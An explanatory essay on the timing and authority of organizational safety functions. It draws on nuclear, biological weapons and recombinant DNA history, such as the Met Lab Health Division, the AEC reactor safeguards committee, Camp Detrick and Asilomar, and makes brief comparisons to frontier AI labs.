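# When engineering organizations create safety functions: before or after capability milestones

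## What counts as a safety function, and what does it mean to create one early or late?

Organizations that build dangerous technology often create a safety function, which is a named role, team, office or committee whose main job is to find and limit the hazards of the organization's own technology. Some set one up before their technology worked, while others waited until people had died, an insurer had insisted on one or a legislature had passed a law. Nuclear, biological, missile, submarine and space programs all faced this choice, as did chemical companies and, more recently, frontier AI labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

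Timing matters because engineers settle much of what makes a machine dangerous before it is built. In *An Introduction to System Safety*, MIT aeronautics professor Nancy Leveson writes that engineers make 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant design decisions in the concept, requirements and architecture stages. She took the figure from a 1980 book by William Johnson and gives no derivation for it, so it is best read as a rule of thumb. Even if the true share were half as large, a safety team created after the first prototype would inherit many of the machine's hazards.

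### What the term covers

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from earlier disasters, defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to a loss but has not yet done so, which distinguishes it from an accident. A safety function must address hazards, so a board that investigates a crash and then dissolves does not count as one.

Careful engineers who have other jobs are not a safety function either. Every designer, manager and engineer on the Atlas and Titan missiles of the 1950s was responsible for safety, according to Leveson's *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003), but it was nobody's main job. Many problems at the interfaces between components went unnoticed until it was too late.

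The three lines of defense model, which became popular in risk management after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, helps define a safety function. The people who build and sell a product manage its risks day to day, a separate group monitors and challenges them, and internal auditors check the whole arrangement and report to the board of directors. A safety function normally belongs to the second group. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts the model to AI companies. Schuett looked for high-quality studies of whether the model reduces risk and found none, so it is more useful for describing safety functions than for prescribing how to organize them.

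Safety research is harder to separate from a safety function, because the same people may do both. Research produces knowledge, such as why a weld cracks or why an AI model misleads its users. An organization can publish a lot of this research without assigning anyone to apply it to the next product. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the International AI Safety Report, contrasts technical AI safety work with Leveson's definition of system safety as "the management of hazards". A research team counts as a safety function if its job also includes changing what the organization builds or releases.

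A safety function works inside an organization, whereas an outside regulator works for the public and polices many organizations. People confuse the two because regulators can order companies to create safety functions. For example, the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality assurance organization* rule, which applies to the storage of spent nuclear fuel, requires a license holder to run a quality assurance program and to stay responsible for it even if a contractor does the work. The program's in-house staff are the safety function, and the rule requires them to have "sufficient authority and organizational freedom" to identify problems and confirm that someone has fixed them.

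### Three kinds of capability milestone

A capability milestone is a dated event that shows a technology can do something new. In a first demonstration, the technology works once, usually with its builders watching, as when a reactor sustains a chain reaction or a rocket leaves the pad. First operational use comes when someone relies on it for a real task, as when a missile goes on alert. In first mass deployment, the technology is in so many places, or has so many users, that a rare fault will appear somewhere. The people at risk also change. A failed demonstration mostly threatens the builders and their neighbors, while a fault in a mass product reaches people who have never heard of the company.

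Whether a safety function is early or late depends on the milestone it is measured against. Suppose an imaginary company builds pilotless aircraft for spraying crops. Its prototype first flies in March 2010, it founds a safety team in January 2012, and a farmer first pays for a flight in June 2013. The team is 22 months late relative to the prototype's flight but 17 months early relative to the first paid flight. Suppose also that the team could only offer opinions until January 2014, when it gained the power to hold back a delivery. Those two years are its lead time, the time between the founding of a safety function and the point at which it can change decisions. If the team is dated from the end of its lead time, it is also seven months late relative to the first paid flight.

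Organizations can also misjudge which milestone they have passed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) lists the mischaracterization of the Shuttle as "operational rather than developmental" among the organizational causes of the accident that destroyed *Columbia* and killed its seven astronauts. Managers who believe a vehicle has finished development have less reason to keep testing it or to treat an odd result as new information.

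### What to ask of each case

Two dates are not enough to compare one safety function with another. The useful facts are these:

- the date of the function's founding;
- the date of the milestone, and which kind it was;
- the trigger, meaning the event or pressure that led to the founding;
- the reporting line, meaning the managers to whom the function answers and who control its budget;
- its authority, meaning what it may do;
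- what happened to it later.

The founding date can be hard to pin down, since a safety function's announcement, first hire and first budget may be many months apart. Considering what triggered its creation helps avoid reading too much into the dates. A team created before its company's first product is early, but it may have been a response to a competitor's accident rather than a result of foresight. Accidents probably also seem a more common trigger than they are, because famous cases tend to be disasters.

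Reporting lines can determine whether a warning reaches anyone able to act on it. Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion* describes a BP refinery in Texas where the process safety manager, who dealt with the risk of fires, explosions and toxic releases, had no direct line to the site's leader. That manager reported instead to the health, safety and environment manager, who did not understand process safety and whose incentive scheme measured only personal safety.

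Money works in the same way. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the Shuttle program's funding affected how much safety work it could "buy" from a NASA center's safety office. The safety experts' livelihoods therefore depended on the managers they were supposed to check.

A common remedy is to give safety staff their own chain of command. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On*, a retrospective on the 1974 explosion at an English chemical plant, recommends separate safety functions under a head who reports directly to the chief executive. *How do organizational structures impact operational safety* proposes that safety experts sit in the operating units but report to senior specialists outside them. David Woods (2012), in *How to design a safety organization*, argues that a safety organization has to be independent, involved, informed and informative, and that these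 requirements conflict. Physical placement matters because staff who work apart from the operating units are free to object but stop hearing what happens there.

Woods also gives a reason to follow a safety function after its creation. After a failure, safety staff feel bold enough to interrupt production, but as the memory fades and the pressure to produce returns, managers begin to work around them. Some functions disappear before this can happen. In the early 1960s, NASA had an Office of Reliability and Quality Assurance, funded by the human space flight program, but it was gone from the organization charts by 1963.

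### The ladder of authority

Authority rises in five steps: advice, access to information, required sign-off, stop authority, and control of requirements and exceptions.

A safety function that can only give advice may be ignored. Leveson's white paper quotes an Air Force account of a safety engineer who advised against continuing a test in a missile silo with a dangerously high concentration of oxygen. The test went ahead, and a fire destroyed the missile. Advisers can also become unwelcome. Woods calls their predicament "cold water and an empty gun" because they raise questions that hold up production but have little to offer when line managers ask for practical help. Some stop raising questions. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff were largely silent in the meetings about the foam strike on *Columbia*.

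Access to information means that safety staff can see designs, test results and operating records without depending on the builders' goodwill. Without it, they argue at a disadvantage. The Board wrote that in NASA's committees the other side "almost always has more information and analytic capability". Schuett reports a related criticism from banking, that overseers may not realize they see only what the risk-takers choose to show them. AI companies closely guard their models and security arrangements, so giving safety staff access is a practical design problem. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats access to sensitive information as one of four main design decisions and favors tiers of access, with an in-house chief auditor at the center.

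Required sign-off goes further, because work cannot pass a fixed point without the function's signature, but the value of that signature depends largely on the analysis behind it. NASA's headquarters safety office signed a Certificate of Flight Readiness before Shuttle launches. The official who organized the safety review behind that signature also advised the Shuttle program on safety, so he had to independently assess his own activities.

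The Board preferred the example of the Aerospace Corporation, a research center that verifies launches for the US Air Force. Its staff start work while engineers are still setting the design requirements, and they have their own laboratories. Before a launch they send the Air Force a formal letter stating that the vehicle is ready, and afterward they review the flight. The Board reported a failure rate of 2.9 percent for these launches, against 14.6 percent in the commercial sector. The two groups may also have differed in many other ways, including their rockets and budgets, so the gap may not be due to the Aerospace Corporation's work alone.

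Stop authority is the power to halt or delay work without the consent of the managers responsible for the schedule. In 2002 a task force supported by the RAND Corporation proposed giving an independent safety body one of "three keys" to each Shuttle launch. NASA and its operating contractor would hold the other two, so the safety body could stop any launch by withholding its key. The Board thought the scheme imperfect and wanted an independent function that could shut down flight preparations, or intervene after launch when something went wrong.

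Stop authority is also easy to claim. In its first briefings, NASA told the Board that any employee could stop an operation at "the mere glimmer of a problem", but the Board concluded that this did not reflect reality. The best evidence of stop authority is a case where someone used it and was not overruled, although a safety function that everyone takes seriously may seldom need to use it.

At the top of the ladder, the function owns the technical requirements and alone may grant exceptions to them. A body that does this from outside the program's management is an independent technical authority. It ranks above stop authority because a stop order depends on somebody noticing a problem, and whoever writes the requirements and grants waivers strongly influences what counts as a problem. The Shuttle illustrates the risk of leaving that power with the program. Its list of critical items included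 4,222 in the gravest category, where a failure would mean the loss of the vehicle and crew. About three quarters of these, 3,233, had waivers, and more than 36 percent of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The Board recommended a technical authority that alone would grant waivers and decide what counted as an anomaly. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

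Organizations do not always take these steps in order. NASA's safety office had a required signature near the top of the process but lacked the means to do its own detailed analysis, so each step is worth checking separately.

### Fly-fix-fly

For a long time engineers worked without safety functions, which was reasonable for many machines. They dealt with obvious hazards in the first design and corrected others as they appeared. In aviation this became known as fly-fix-fly. A company designed an aircraft with the best knowledge it had, flew it until something went wrong or it crashed, fixed the fault and flew again. *The History of System Safety*, the opening chapter of a textbook, says the method "obviously worked best with low, slow aircraft".

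A crash of such an aircraft killed few people and cost little by later standards. Corrections also stayed useful because the next aircraft was much like the last. Leveson gives this second reason to explain why the method worked for airliners and nuclear power plants, whose basic designs change slowly. When airlines adopted new technology, such as computerized flight controls and cockpit displays, accident rates on those aircraft rose and pilots began making different kinds of errors. Learning from crashes could mean heavy losses even in peacetime. Between 1952 and 1966, the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, and 8,547 people died in them.

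Fly-fix-fly fails when even the first accident is unacceptable, such as an accidental nuclear detonation or the loss of a crew on a spacecraft's first flight. Such systems were also new, complicated and hard to test often, so engineers had little time to gain experience with them. The method also mainly prevents repeats of past accidents. In 1999, for example, a Titan rocket left a Milstar military satellite in a useless orbit, at a cost of $800 million for the satellite and $433 million for the launcher. The program's risk analysis had covered only problems from earlier launches. It rated the preparation of software constants, a critical factor in the loss, as low risk because that step had never caused trouble before.

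The alternative is system safety, a discipline that grew out of American missile programs. Engineers look for hazards across the whole system and remove or control them before the design is final. Mehringer's *System safety from a discipline perspective* quotes a US Air Force definition that calls for "acceptable risk" within the limits of effectiveness, time and cost, rather than absolute safety. This approach requires safety staff to be at work while the machine is still a concept, before the first demonstration.

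## Why did the atomic bomb project have a safety team before its first reactor ran?

In July 1942, the physicist Arthur Compton set up a Health Division at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which was building the world's first nuclear reactor for the American atomic bomb project. The reactor, Chicago Pile-1, first ran about five months later, on December 2. Compton acted early mainly because X-rays and radium had already injured and killed people, and the laboratory's scientists expected to work beside much stronger sources of radiation.

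### A hazard with a history

Wilhelm Roentgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and by 1898 the Roentgen Society had a committee on X-ray injuries, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Health Physics & Nuclear Medicine Before the Manhattan Project* (2017). Even so, manufacturers later put radium in medicines, cosmetics and watch-dial paint. In 1924 the physicist Arthur Mutscheller set the first exposure limit at one hundredth of the dose known to redden the skin, spread over a month. Experts lowered the limit several times in the 1930s.

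Many of the Chicago physicists knew that X-rays and radium had injured or killed European researchers. *Effects of Radiation* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014) quotes Compton's recollection that "our physicists became worried." They were about to handle materials "millions of times more active" than those of the early experimenters, and they wondered how long they would live.

At a chemistry conference in April 1942, project scientists discussed waste disposal, the contamination of air and groundwater, and the protection of workers. The Department of Energy's *Life at the Met Lab* describes the scientists themselves as the most ardent supporters of health protection. Compton founded the health division three months after the conference, prompted by a forecast of harm that was based on real casualties in medicine and industry.

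### What the division did before the reactor ran

Compton hired Robert Stone, a radiologist at the University of California, to lead the division. Stone at first split his time between Chicago and San Francisco. Compton gave the division the equal aims of protecting the project's workers and protecting the public from the project.

The division's first jobs were shielding, measuring instruments, exposure limits and medical care. Ernest Wollan, a physicist who had studied X-rays and cosmic rays with Compton, worked out the shielding Chicago Pile-1 would need. He also led the division's Health Physics Section, a group of eight that the Health Physics Society (2024) describes as the first distinct administrative unit for radiation protection.

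Measuring each worker's exposure was harder. According to ORAU's *It Belonged to Wollan* (1996), pocket instruments were prone to error and existing photographic film methods were poor. Wollan and a colleague began improving the film in September 1942, but the section did not issue standardized film badges until late 1943, about a year after the reactor first ran. In its first five months, the division could therefore answer a design question about shielding but could not keep reliable records of individual doses.

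On December 2, Wollan placed an electroscope, an instrument that loses electric charge when exposed to radiation, on the balcony above the reactor. A movie camera recorded its readings. Wollan seems to have spent part of the day walking the streets outside the stadium that housed the reactor, using a survey instrument to check the shielding calculations.

Robert Stone's medical staff had to set limits for radiation and toxic materials from very little prewar data, and they knew almost nothing about the hazards of the new substances a reactor would create. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert S. Stone* describes the early treatment for exposure as "vacations, transfusions, and hope".

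The new specialty was called "health physics". ORAU's *Why Did They Call It That?*, a history of nuclear terms, concludes that Stone or Compton most likely coined the name. Stone defined it in 1946 as the use of physical methods to find hazards to workers' health. Raymond Finkle, an early employee, remembered that it at first meant only the physics section of the Health Division. He said it also helped with security, because "radiation protection" might have attracted attention and "health physics" meant nothing to outsiders.

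### Why early action was possible

The first exposure limit came 26 years after the Roentgen Society's injury committee, so knowing about a hazard does not guarantee a quick response. Three other conditions probably helped in Chicago.

The most important reason was that the people at risk had influence. The physicists would work beside the reactor, the project could not easily replace them, and they could raise their worries directly with the laboratory's director. Women who painted watch dials with radium had no comparable influence over their employers.

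It also helped that the government was paying for the whole project, because Compton did not have to justify a safety group to investors or weigh its cost against sales. A specialist group could even speed up the project. According to *Health Physics*, a chapter in the reference work *Nuclear Energy*, Compton and Stone wanted people whose sole responsibility was to protect workers while the rest of the project moved as rapidly as possible.

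Secrecy spared the scientists a public argument about radiation in the middle of Chicago, but it also shut out the insurers, reporters and state inspectors who might have demanded protection. The initiative therefore had to come from inside the project, and if Compton had ignored the physicists, no outsider would have known enough to object.

### How much power it had

The Health Division could measure, calculate and advise, but had little power to make the Army listen. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes it as "small, isolated from the centers of power". It relied on the Manhattan District, the Army organization that ran the bomb project, for funding and permission to do research. Construction had already begun at the project's other sites, and the division came under pressure to accept the dose limits industry had used before the war.

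In the spring of 1943, General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, created a separate Medical Section with authority over Stone's program. Groves was frustrated that the scientists' efforts to define hazards that still seemed abstract could delay the weapon. He chose Stafford Warren to run the section, a doctor who had worked for the Eastman company and knew the demands of industrial production. Warren also became Groves's personal physician.

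Under the new reporting line, the safety staff ultimately answered to Groves, who was responsible for the schedule. Stone and Warren clashed over military oversight and over whether to concentrate on immediate wartime needs or on learning about long-term effects. Groves chose this arrangement because he believed he was in a race against Germany, but it gave the safety staff no authority to stop work.

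Even so, the division grew to more than 200 people, and the wider project copied its structure. The National Park Service's *Health Physics* describes how Herbert Parker, one of the first health physicists, went to Washington State in 1944 to set up a monitoring program at the Hanford plutonium plant. Groves cut the Chicago laboratory heavily in early 1945, and by March every division except the health staff had lost at least 20 percent of its employees.

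Its research also corrected scientists' early belief that plutonium was much safer than radium. By 1945, Stone had concluded from animal studies that plutonium was 20 times as toxic as they had thought. But some of the research was harmful or reckless. Stone had a significant role in overseeing experiments between 1945 and 1947 in which doctors injected people with plutonium.

### The deaths at Los Alamos

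The project's early start on radiation safety did not prevent two deaths at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. Physicists there studied how close a piece of plutonium was to a chain reaction by surrounding it with a reflector, a material that sends escaping neutrons back into the metal. If they added too much reflector, the plutonium went critical and released a burst of radiation.

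Harry Daghlian was fatally injured in a criticality accident on August 21, 1945, and Louis Slotin in another on May 21, 1946. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* (1971) lists the same cause for both, "hand stacking reflector". The accidents involved reflectors of different materials but the same 6.2-kilogram plutonium core.

The laboratory had also received a milder warning during an earlier series of experiments with a machine called the Dragon. Two bursts were larger than expected and exposed staff to about 25 rads each, according to Los Alamos slides published by the American Nuclear Society. That dose caused no lasting harm. Daghlian and Slotin both took part in the experiments.

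The experimenters had taken some precautions. After the flash in 1946, Slotin's colleagues hurried to the gate and drove to the infirmary in "escape cars", according to an account quoted in the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*. The cars could only speed up treatment after an accident. The Atomic Energy Commission's list gives physical causes but not the written rules of the time, so it doesn't show whether either man broke a rule.

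For nine months after Daghlian's accident, physicists continued to build up reflectors by hand. Only after the second death did Los Alamos end all hands-on experiments of this kind and switch to remote-controlled machines, as APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014) reports. Scientists then worked about a quarter of a mile from the material, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Dragon Bites Twice*.

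Part of the explanation may be that health physicists had prepared for a different kind of danger. Film badges and exposure limits help with doses that build up over days or months, while a supervisor can still move a worker to another job. A criticality burst delivers its dose before anyone can read an instrument. Protecting workers from bursts meant changing how physicists ran their experiments, which required authority over those experiments.

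### Trials on paper

After the war, a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), took over the bomb project. In June 1947 it created a Reactor Safeguard Committee of outside experts, chaired by the physicist Edward Teller, to examine the hazards of each reactor the AEC planned. This was four and a half years after Chicago Pile-1 first ran, but ten years before Shippingport, the first full-scale American nuclear power station, started up in December 1957. The power companies founded their own safety body only after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

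Teller rejected fly-fix-fly explicitly. A mistake in an aircraft might kill 150 people, he argued, but a reactor that released its radioactive contents in the wrong place could endanger a whole city. "The trials had to be on paper," he said, as the NRC's *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom* recounts. (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is the AEC's successor as the American reactor regulator.)

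The committee's method had three steps:

1. The reactor's designers described the worst plausible accident and showed how their design would prevent it or limit the damage.
2. The committee tried to think of a plausible accident that was worse.
3. If it succeeded, it judged the designers' analysis inadequate.

By 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission required a written hazards report on every planned reactor. The committee could only review accidents that somebody had imagined, which was a weakness of the method. The first engineer to join the committee thought safeguards should come from operating experience, and he doubted that anyone could set them for such new reactors. He resigned after one meeting, citing other duties.

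The members of the AEC's Reactor Safeguard Committee were part-time advisers who met only 20 times in six years. They judged technical hazards, while the AEC's commissioners kept the decision about how to balance safety against the rest of the program. Teller compared the committee's popularity to a traffic cop's, and friends called it the "Committee for Reactor Prevention".

Its advice had more influence when the AEC controlled something the builder needed. North Carolina State College, which built the first civilian reactor, could not begin construction until it had dealt with the most important safety questions in the design. The AEC then withheld the uranium fuel until the college had answered the rest and passed a final inspection. The reactor first ran in September 1953.

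### How far away should people live?

By 1948 the committee also had a rule of thumb for the distance between a reactor and the public. The early government reactors had no containment building, meaning a sealed structure to hold in radioactive material after an accident. The committee therefore assumed that half of the radioactive products of fission would escape in a cloud. It allowed for the weather and for the time people needed to leave, and it set the boundary where a person would receive 300 roentgens over the whole body, which is an extremely severe dose. The result was a simple formula:

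R = 0.01 × √P

R is the radius in miles of the area that the reactor's operator must control, and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts.

For a small reactor producing 10 megawatts (10,000 kilowatts) of heat, the square root of the output in kilowatts is 100, so the radius is one mile and the controlled area is about 3 square miles.

A large power station generating 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces roughly 3,000 megawatts (3 million kilowatts) of heat. The square root of 3 million is about 1,732, so the radius is about 17 miles and the area is about 940 square miles.

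The radius grows slowly with power, but the area grows in direct proportion to power. This suited a government that could build in deserts, but power companies wanted stations near their customers because transmission lines cost money.

Engineers began to replace distance with containment. General Electric enclosed a reactor for Naval Reactors, the Navy's propulsion program, in a large steel structure at West Milton, New York, and designers of power stations did the same. Containment made sites near towns possible, but the AEC had no standard for how much distance a containment building could replace, so its advisers judged each case separately. In 1958 they accepted a site close to the growing town of Elk River, Minnesota, and admitted that they had relaxed their earlier practice.

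### The dispute over the Fermi plant

In 1953 the AEC merged the committee with a second panel on reactor sites to form the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and made the AEC responsible for both promoting and regulating the industry. The new committee now reviewed private reactors as well as the AEC's own, so its role moved closer to that of an outside regulator.

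The hardest early test of its influence came in 1956. The Power Reactor Development Company, a group led by the head of Detroit Edison, wanted to build the Enrico Fermi plant on Lake Erie, 29 miles from Detroit and 7 miles from Monroe, a city of 20,000. It would be a fast breeder, a reactor that makes at least as much fuel as it uses. Its coolant would be liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

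Under the 1948 formula, the company's 100-megawatt (electric) plant would have needed a controlled radius of about 5.5 miles. The company had 900 acres, about 1.4 square miles, and relied on a gastight steel containment building.

There was little experience with breeder reactors, and it was discouraging. In November 1955, a much smaller experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted during a test that lasted about two seconds. On June 6, 1956, the committee wrote to the AEC that it knew of no facts showing the Fermi reactor to be unsafe for the site, but that it did not have enough information to assure anyone that the plant could run there without danger to the public. It asked for a larger research program, including tests of whether melted fuel could break through the containment.

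Harvey Brooks, a Harvard engineering professor on the committee, explained why calculation might not be enough. New technologies, he wrote, regularly surprise their designers, often because of details that look trivial. A prototype reveals such surprises, which experiments designed to answer known questions may miss. Some members wanted a prototype at a remote site whatever the experiments showed. The committee's first engineer, who had resigned nine years earlier, had also argued for the value of experience.

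The AEC's staff acknowledged gaps but expected the company to close them before it applied for an operating license. On August 1 the commissioners voted three to one for a conditional construction permit. Harold Vance, who voted in favor, acknowledged that they would not ordinarily issue a permit without being satisfied about safety, but he feared that waiting would delay an important program. Thomas Murray voted against it because the committee had not changed its view.

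The commissioners may not have overruled their advisers. Rogers McCullough, the committee's chairman, told his colleagues a week later that he did not think the AEC had gone against their advice, since it had tied the project to more research. The committee had questioned whether the plant could operate safely, and the permit allowed only construction.

The AEC's handling of the letter is harder to defend. On June 28, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss told a House subcommittee that he planned to attend the plant's groundbreaking, although the application was still under review. The next day Murray read the letter's conclusions to the same subcommittee. The AEC then asked the congressional committee that oversaw it to keep the full letter confidential, and refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy. Officials argued that publication would damage the independence of advisers and staff, but the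 AEC's licensing chief had already given the company a copy in mid-June. The AEC released the letter in October and admitted that asking for confidentiality had been a mistake.

Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the committee in law, according to the NRC's *A Compilation of Reports of The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards 1957-1984* (1985). The AEC now had to send the committee every power reactor application and publish the committee's reports. Representative Chet Holifield also proposed an amendment that would have given the committee stop authority by letting an unfavorable report block a license, but the House overwhelmingly rejected it.

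Three labor unions challenged the Fermi permit, and in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two. The majority reasoned that reactor technology was changing fast and that engineers might solve existing problems during construction. Justice William Douglas wrote in dissent that once a company has spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". The plant went into operation, and in October 1966 part of its fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

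## How did advance safety review work in biology and in the Moon landings?

The American biological weapons laboratory, the first genetic engineers and the Apollo program all set up safety reviews before anyone used their technology on a large scale. The committee that planned a quarantine against lunar microbes started work three and a half years before the first landing, but it had the least influence over the schedule.

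### Camp Detrick's safety division

The US Army opened Camp Detrick, its biological weapons laboratory in Maryland, on April 20, 1943, according to a wartime chronology cited by the University of Oxford. In *Safety Program at Camp Detrick 1944 to 1953* (1953), Arnold Wedum, a doctor who arrived in 1946 and directed the safety division, wrote that the program started in 1944. His infection records begin in 1943, so the safety program probably started slightly after the first work with dangerous microbes.

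According to Wedum's report, bacteriologists had borrowed almost all their equipment from chemists, and a fairly high percentage of those who handled disease-causing microbes eventually became infected. Many laboratories accepted these infections as inevitable, but Detrick's safety staff believed they could make the work reasonably safe.

Safety efforts during the war did not prevent infections among workers. Wedum counted 26 cases of anthrax, 23 of tularemia and 18 of brucellosis, a lingering fever that people usually catch from livestock. Six of the 13 people who worked with glanders, a disease of horses, caught it within a year. *Pandora's Gamble* (2023) reports that more than 145 workers had confirmed infections between 1943 and 1950. Nobody died in the first several years, but some workers never fully recovered, and a later case of inhaled anthrax was fatal.

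The safety division's most important tool was the ventilated cabinet, an enclosure that keeps airborne microbes away from the person working with them. The safest design, Class III, was completely closed, and workers reached inside through attached gloves. The division also tested air filters, checked the sewage system, trained staff and investigated accidents. It sometimes re-enacted an accident using a harmless microbe to estimate how much of the dangerous one a worker had inhaled.

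Vaccines were a weaker defense. By 1953 more than 250 employees were receiving ten vaccines each, but the tularemia vaccine made the illness milder and seldom prevented it. Another vaccine, against a virus that normally infects horses, made 14 people ill.

Excluding those 14, the number of workers hospitalized with infections rose from 14 in 1949 to 28 in 1951, then fell to 22 in 1952. Wedum credited the fall to the cabinets, which became common in 1951. The yearly totals are weak evidence for this, because the 1952 figure was still higher than the 1950 figure and the amount of work had also changed.

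A comparison between buildings is more convincing. Infections stopped in two buildings after engineers installed cabinets. Staff in one of them handled brucellosis bacteria throughout 1952 without a case, which had never happened before at Detrick. In three buildings with little or no such equipment, infections continued with "monotonous regularity". The cabinets may not explain the whole difference, because staff in the buildings handled different microbes and Wedum thought good supervisors mattered as much as good equipment.

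By 1953 the safety director could, at least on paper, order existing operations to stop, though he could also tolerate some of them if a remedy was in sight. He could not accept a new hazardous operation unless it had adequate protection from the start. As a result, Wedum reported, parts of three new research programs, including one on combining different agents, were "not permissible with present facilities".

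He was less strict with work already under way. The poorly equipped buildings stayed open while their staff kept falling ill, mainly because Detrick had too few engineers to build and install the cabinets. Outside contractors were hard to use because they would have needed vaccinations and might have become infected. Two employees' wives, who had never worked at the camp and were not vaccinated, caught diseases that their husbands' laboratories were studying.

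Detrick's methods spread well beyond the Army. Health.mil's *Human Subject Research at Fort Detrick* (2015) credits Detrick's cabinets and sealed "hot suites" with setting the standards for laboratory biosafety. The American Biological Safety Association traces its history to a meeting at Detrick, where safety staff from the Army's three main biological warfare laboratories compared experiences.

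### The pause in genetic engineering

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join genes from a monkey virus to genes from bacteria. The virus, SV40, causes tumors in hamsters and had already contaminated some batches of polio vaccine. Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer workshop, and on June 28 the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. As Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Pollack worried about putting genes from a tumor virus into a microbe that lives in the human gut.

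Two years later, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, joined pieces of DNA from different sources and put this recombinant DNA into bacteria, which copied it. This was the first practical method for copying recombinant DNA.

Other scientists reacted quickly. At a conference in June 1973 they voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. The academy appointed a panel under Berg, which published a letter on July 26, 1974, asking researchers to postpone two types of experiment:

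- giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not naturally have;
- joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

Cohen and Boyer also signed the letter, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. The letter had no legal force, and the pause depended on scientists' willingness to wait.

The panel also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to create an advisory committee. NIH established the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee on October 7, 1974, about a year after Cohen and Boyer's demonstration but eight years before the first drug made with the technique, human insulin, was approved in 1982. The committee was created because the researchers themselves predicted possible harm, before anyone had fallen ill.

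In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the debate over this research in the Boston area, notes that the scientists discussed the conditions for the research rather than whether it should happen. They agreed to match the precautions for each experiment to its estimated risk.

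NIH turned this principle into guidelines, which it released on June 23, 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. They set out four levels of laboratory containment, from level one, for organisms that scientists considered harmless, to level four, which required airlocks, elaborate ventilation and protective clothing.

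### How advice became binding

NIH immediately applied the guidelines to its own laboratories and to everyone it funded (NIH 1976), so university scientists who ignored them risked losing their grants. Other federal agencies then agreed to require the same of the researchers they funded. The advisory committee made recommendations, and the director of NIH made the final decisions.

Officials in Washington could not watch every laboratory, so the system also relied on institutional biosafety committees at the universities and institutes doing the research. In January 1979 NIH gave these institutions more responsibility for interpreting and enforcing the rules. From 1980, many scientists using the most common laboratory strain of bacteria had to notify only their local committee.

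The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reports that most of industry chose to comply. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* instead reports that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies used their own powers to make the few private laboratories comply. Between 1976 and 1979, Congress considered at least twelve bills to regulate the research but passed none.

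Some cities acted on their own. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, considered whether to regulate the research. It later created a committee to inspect laboratories and review proposed experiments. The council treated the experiments as a matter of public health in a crowded city rather than of national research policy.

### Loosening the rules

NIH relaxed the guidelines as experience accumulated. By 1978 it had concluded that the first version was stricter than necessary. A new version required less strict precautions for experiments with *E. coli*, the gut bacterium that most researchers used, because none of these experiments had caused harm. It also included a procedure for future changes, with public notice and open meetings.

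Further reductions followed in January and November 1980. In July 1981, NIH exempted most work with *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that scientists used in about 80 percent of recombinant DNA studies.

Two scientists went further and proposed making the guidelines voluntary. One of them, David Baltimore, had helped write the 1974 letter. In February 1982, the advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 for simpler rules that would remain mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The acting director of NIH accepted their choice and published the new version that April.

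The National Library of Medicine points out that no recombinant DNA experiment caused an epidemic in the following three decades, but this does not show that the guidelines prevented one. By 1982 many scientists believed they had initially overestimated the danger. If they were right, looser rules might have worked just as well. The scientists of 1974 could not have known this, and their caution held back research fairly little. The pause lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments, though stricter containment slowed other work for longer.

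### Did the scientists ask too narrow a question?

Critics argued that the Asilomar scientists had reduced a large question to one they could answer in a laboratory. The scientists concentrated on accidental infection and escape, but the public debate before Asilomar had been much wider. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of that debate, describes how newspapers and scientists argued in the early 1970s about "human genetic engineering" and what it might do to society. Other critics objected to any rearrangement of the genetic code.

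The guidelines also lacked a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons. The advisory committee considered one in June 1982 but decided against it because its members thought the 1972 international convention against biological weapons already covered such work. The convention bound governments, but a ban in the guidelines would also have put violators' grants at risk.

The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected to NIH regulating the research because it also funded most of it, which he considered an irreconcilable conflict of interest. The Atomic Energy Commission had faced a similar problem when it both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors.

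Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, defended the arrangement by arguing that scientists were more likely to accept guidelines than laws, and that NIH could revise guidelines quickly as it learned more. He also opened the advisory committee's meetings to the public. When the government added non-scientists to the committee in 1978, Fredrickson at first doubted that they could follow the technical issues. He later welcomed the change because it eased the political conflict.

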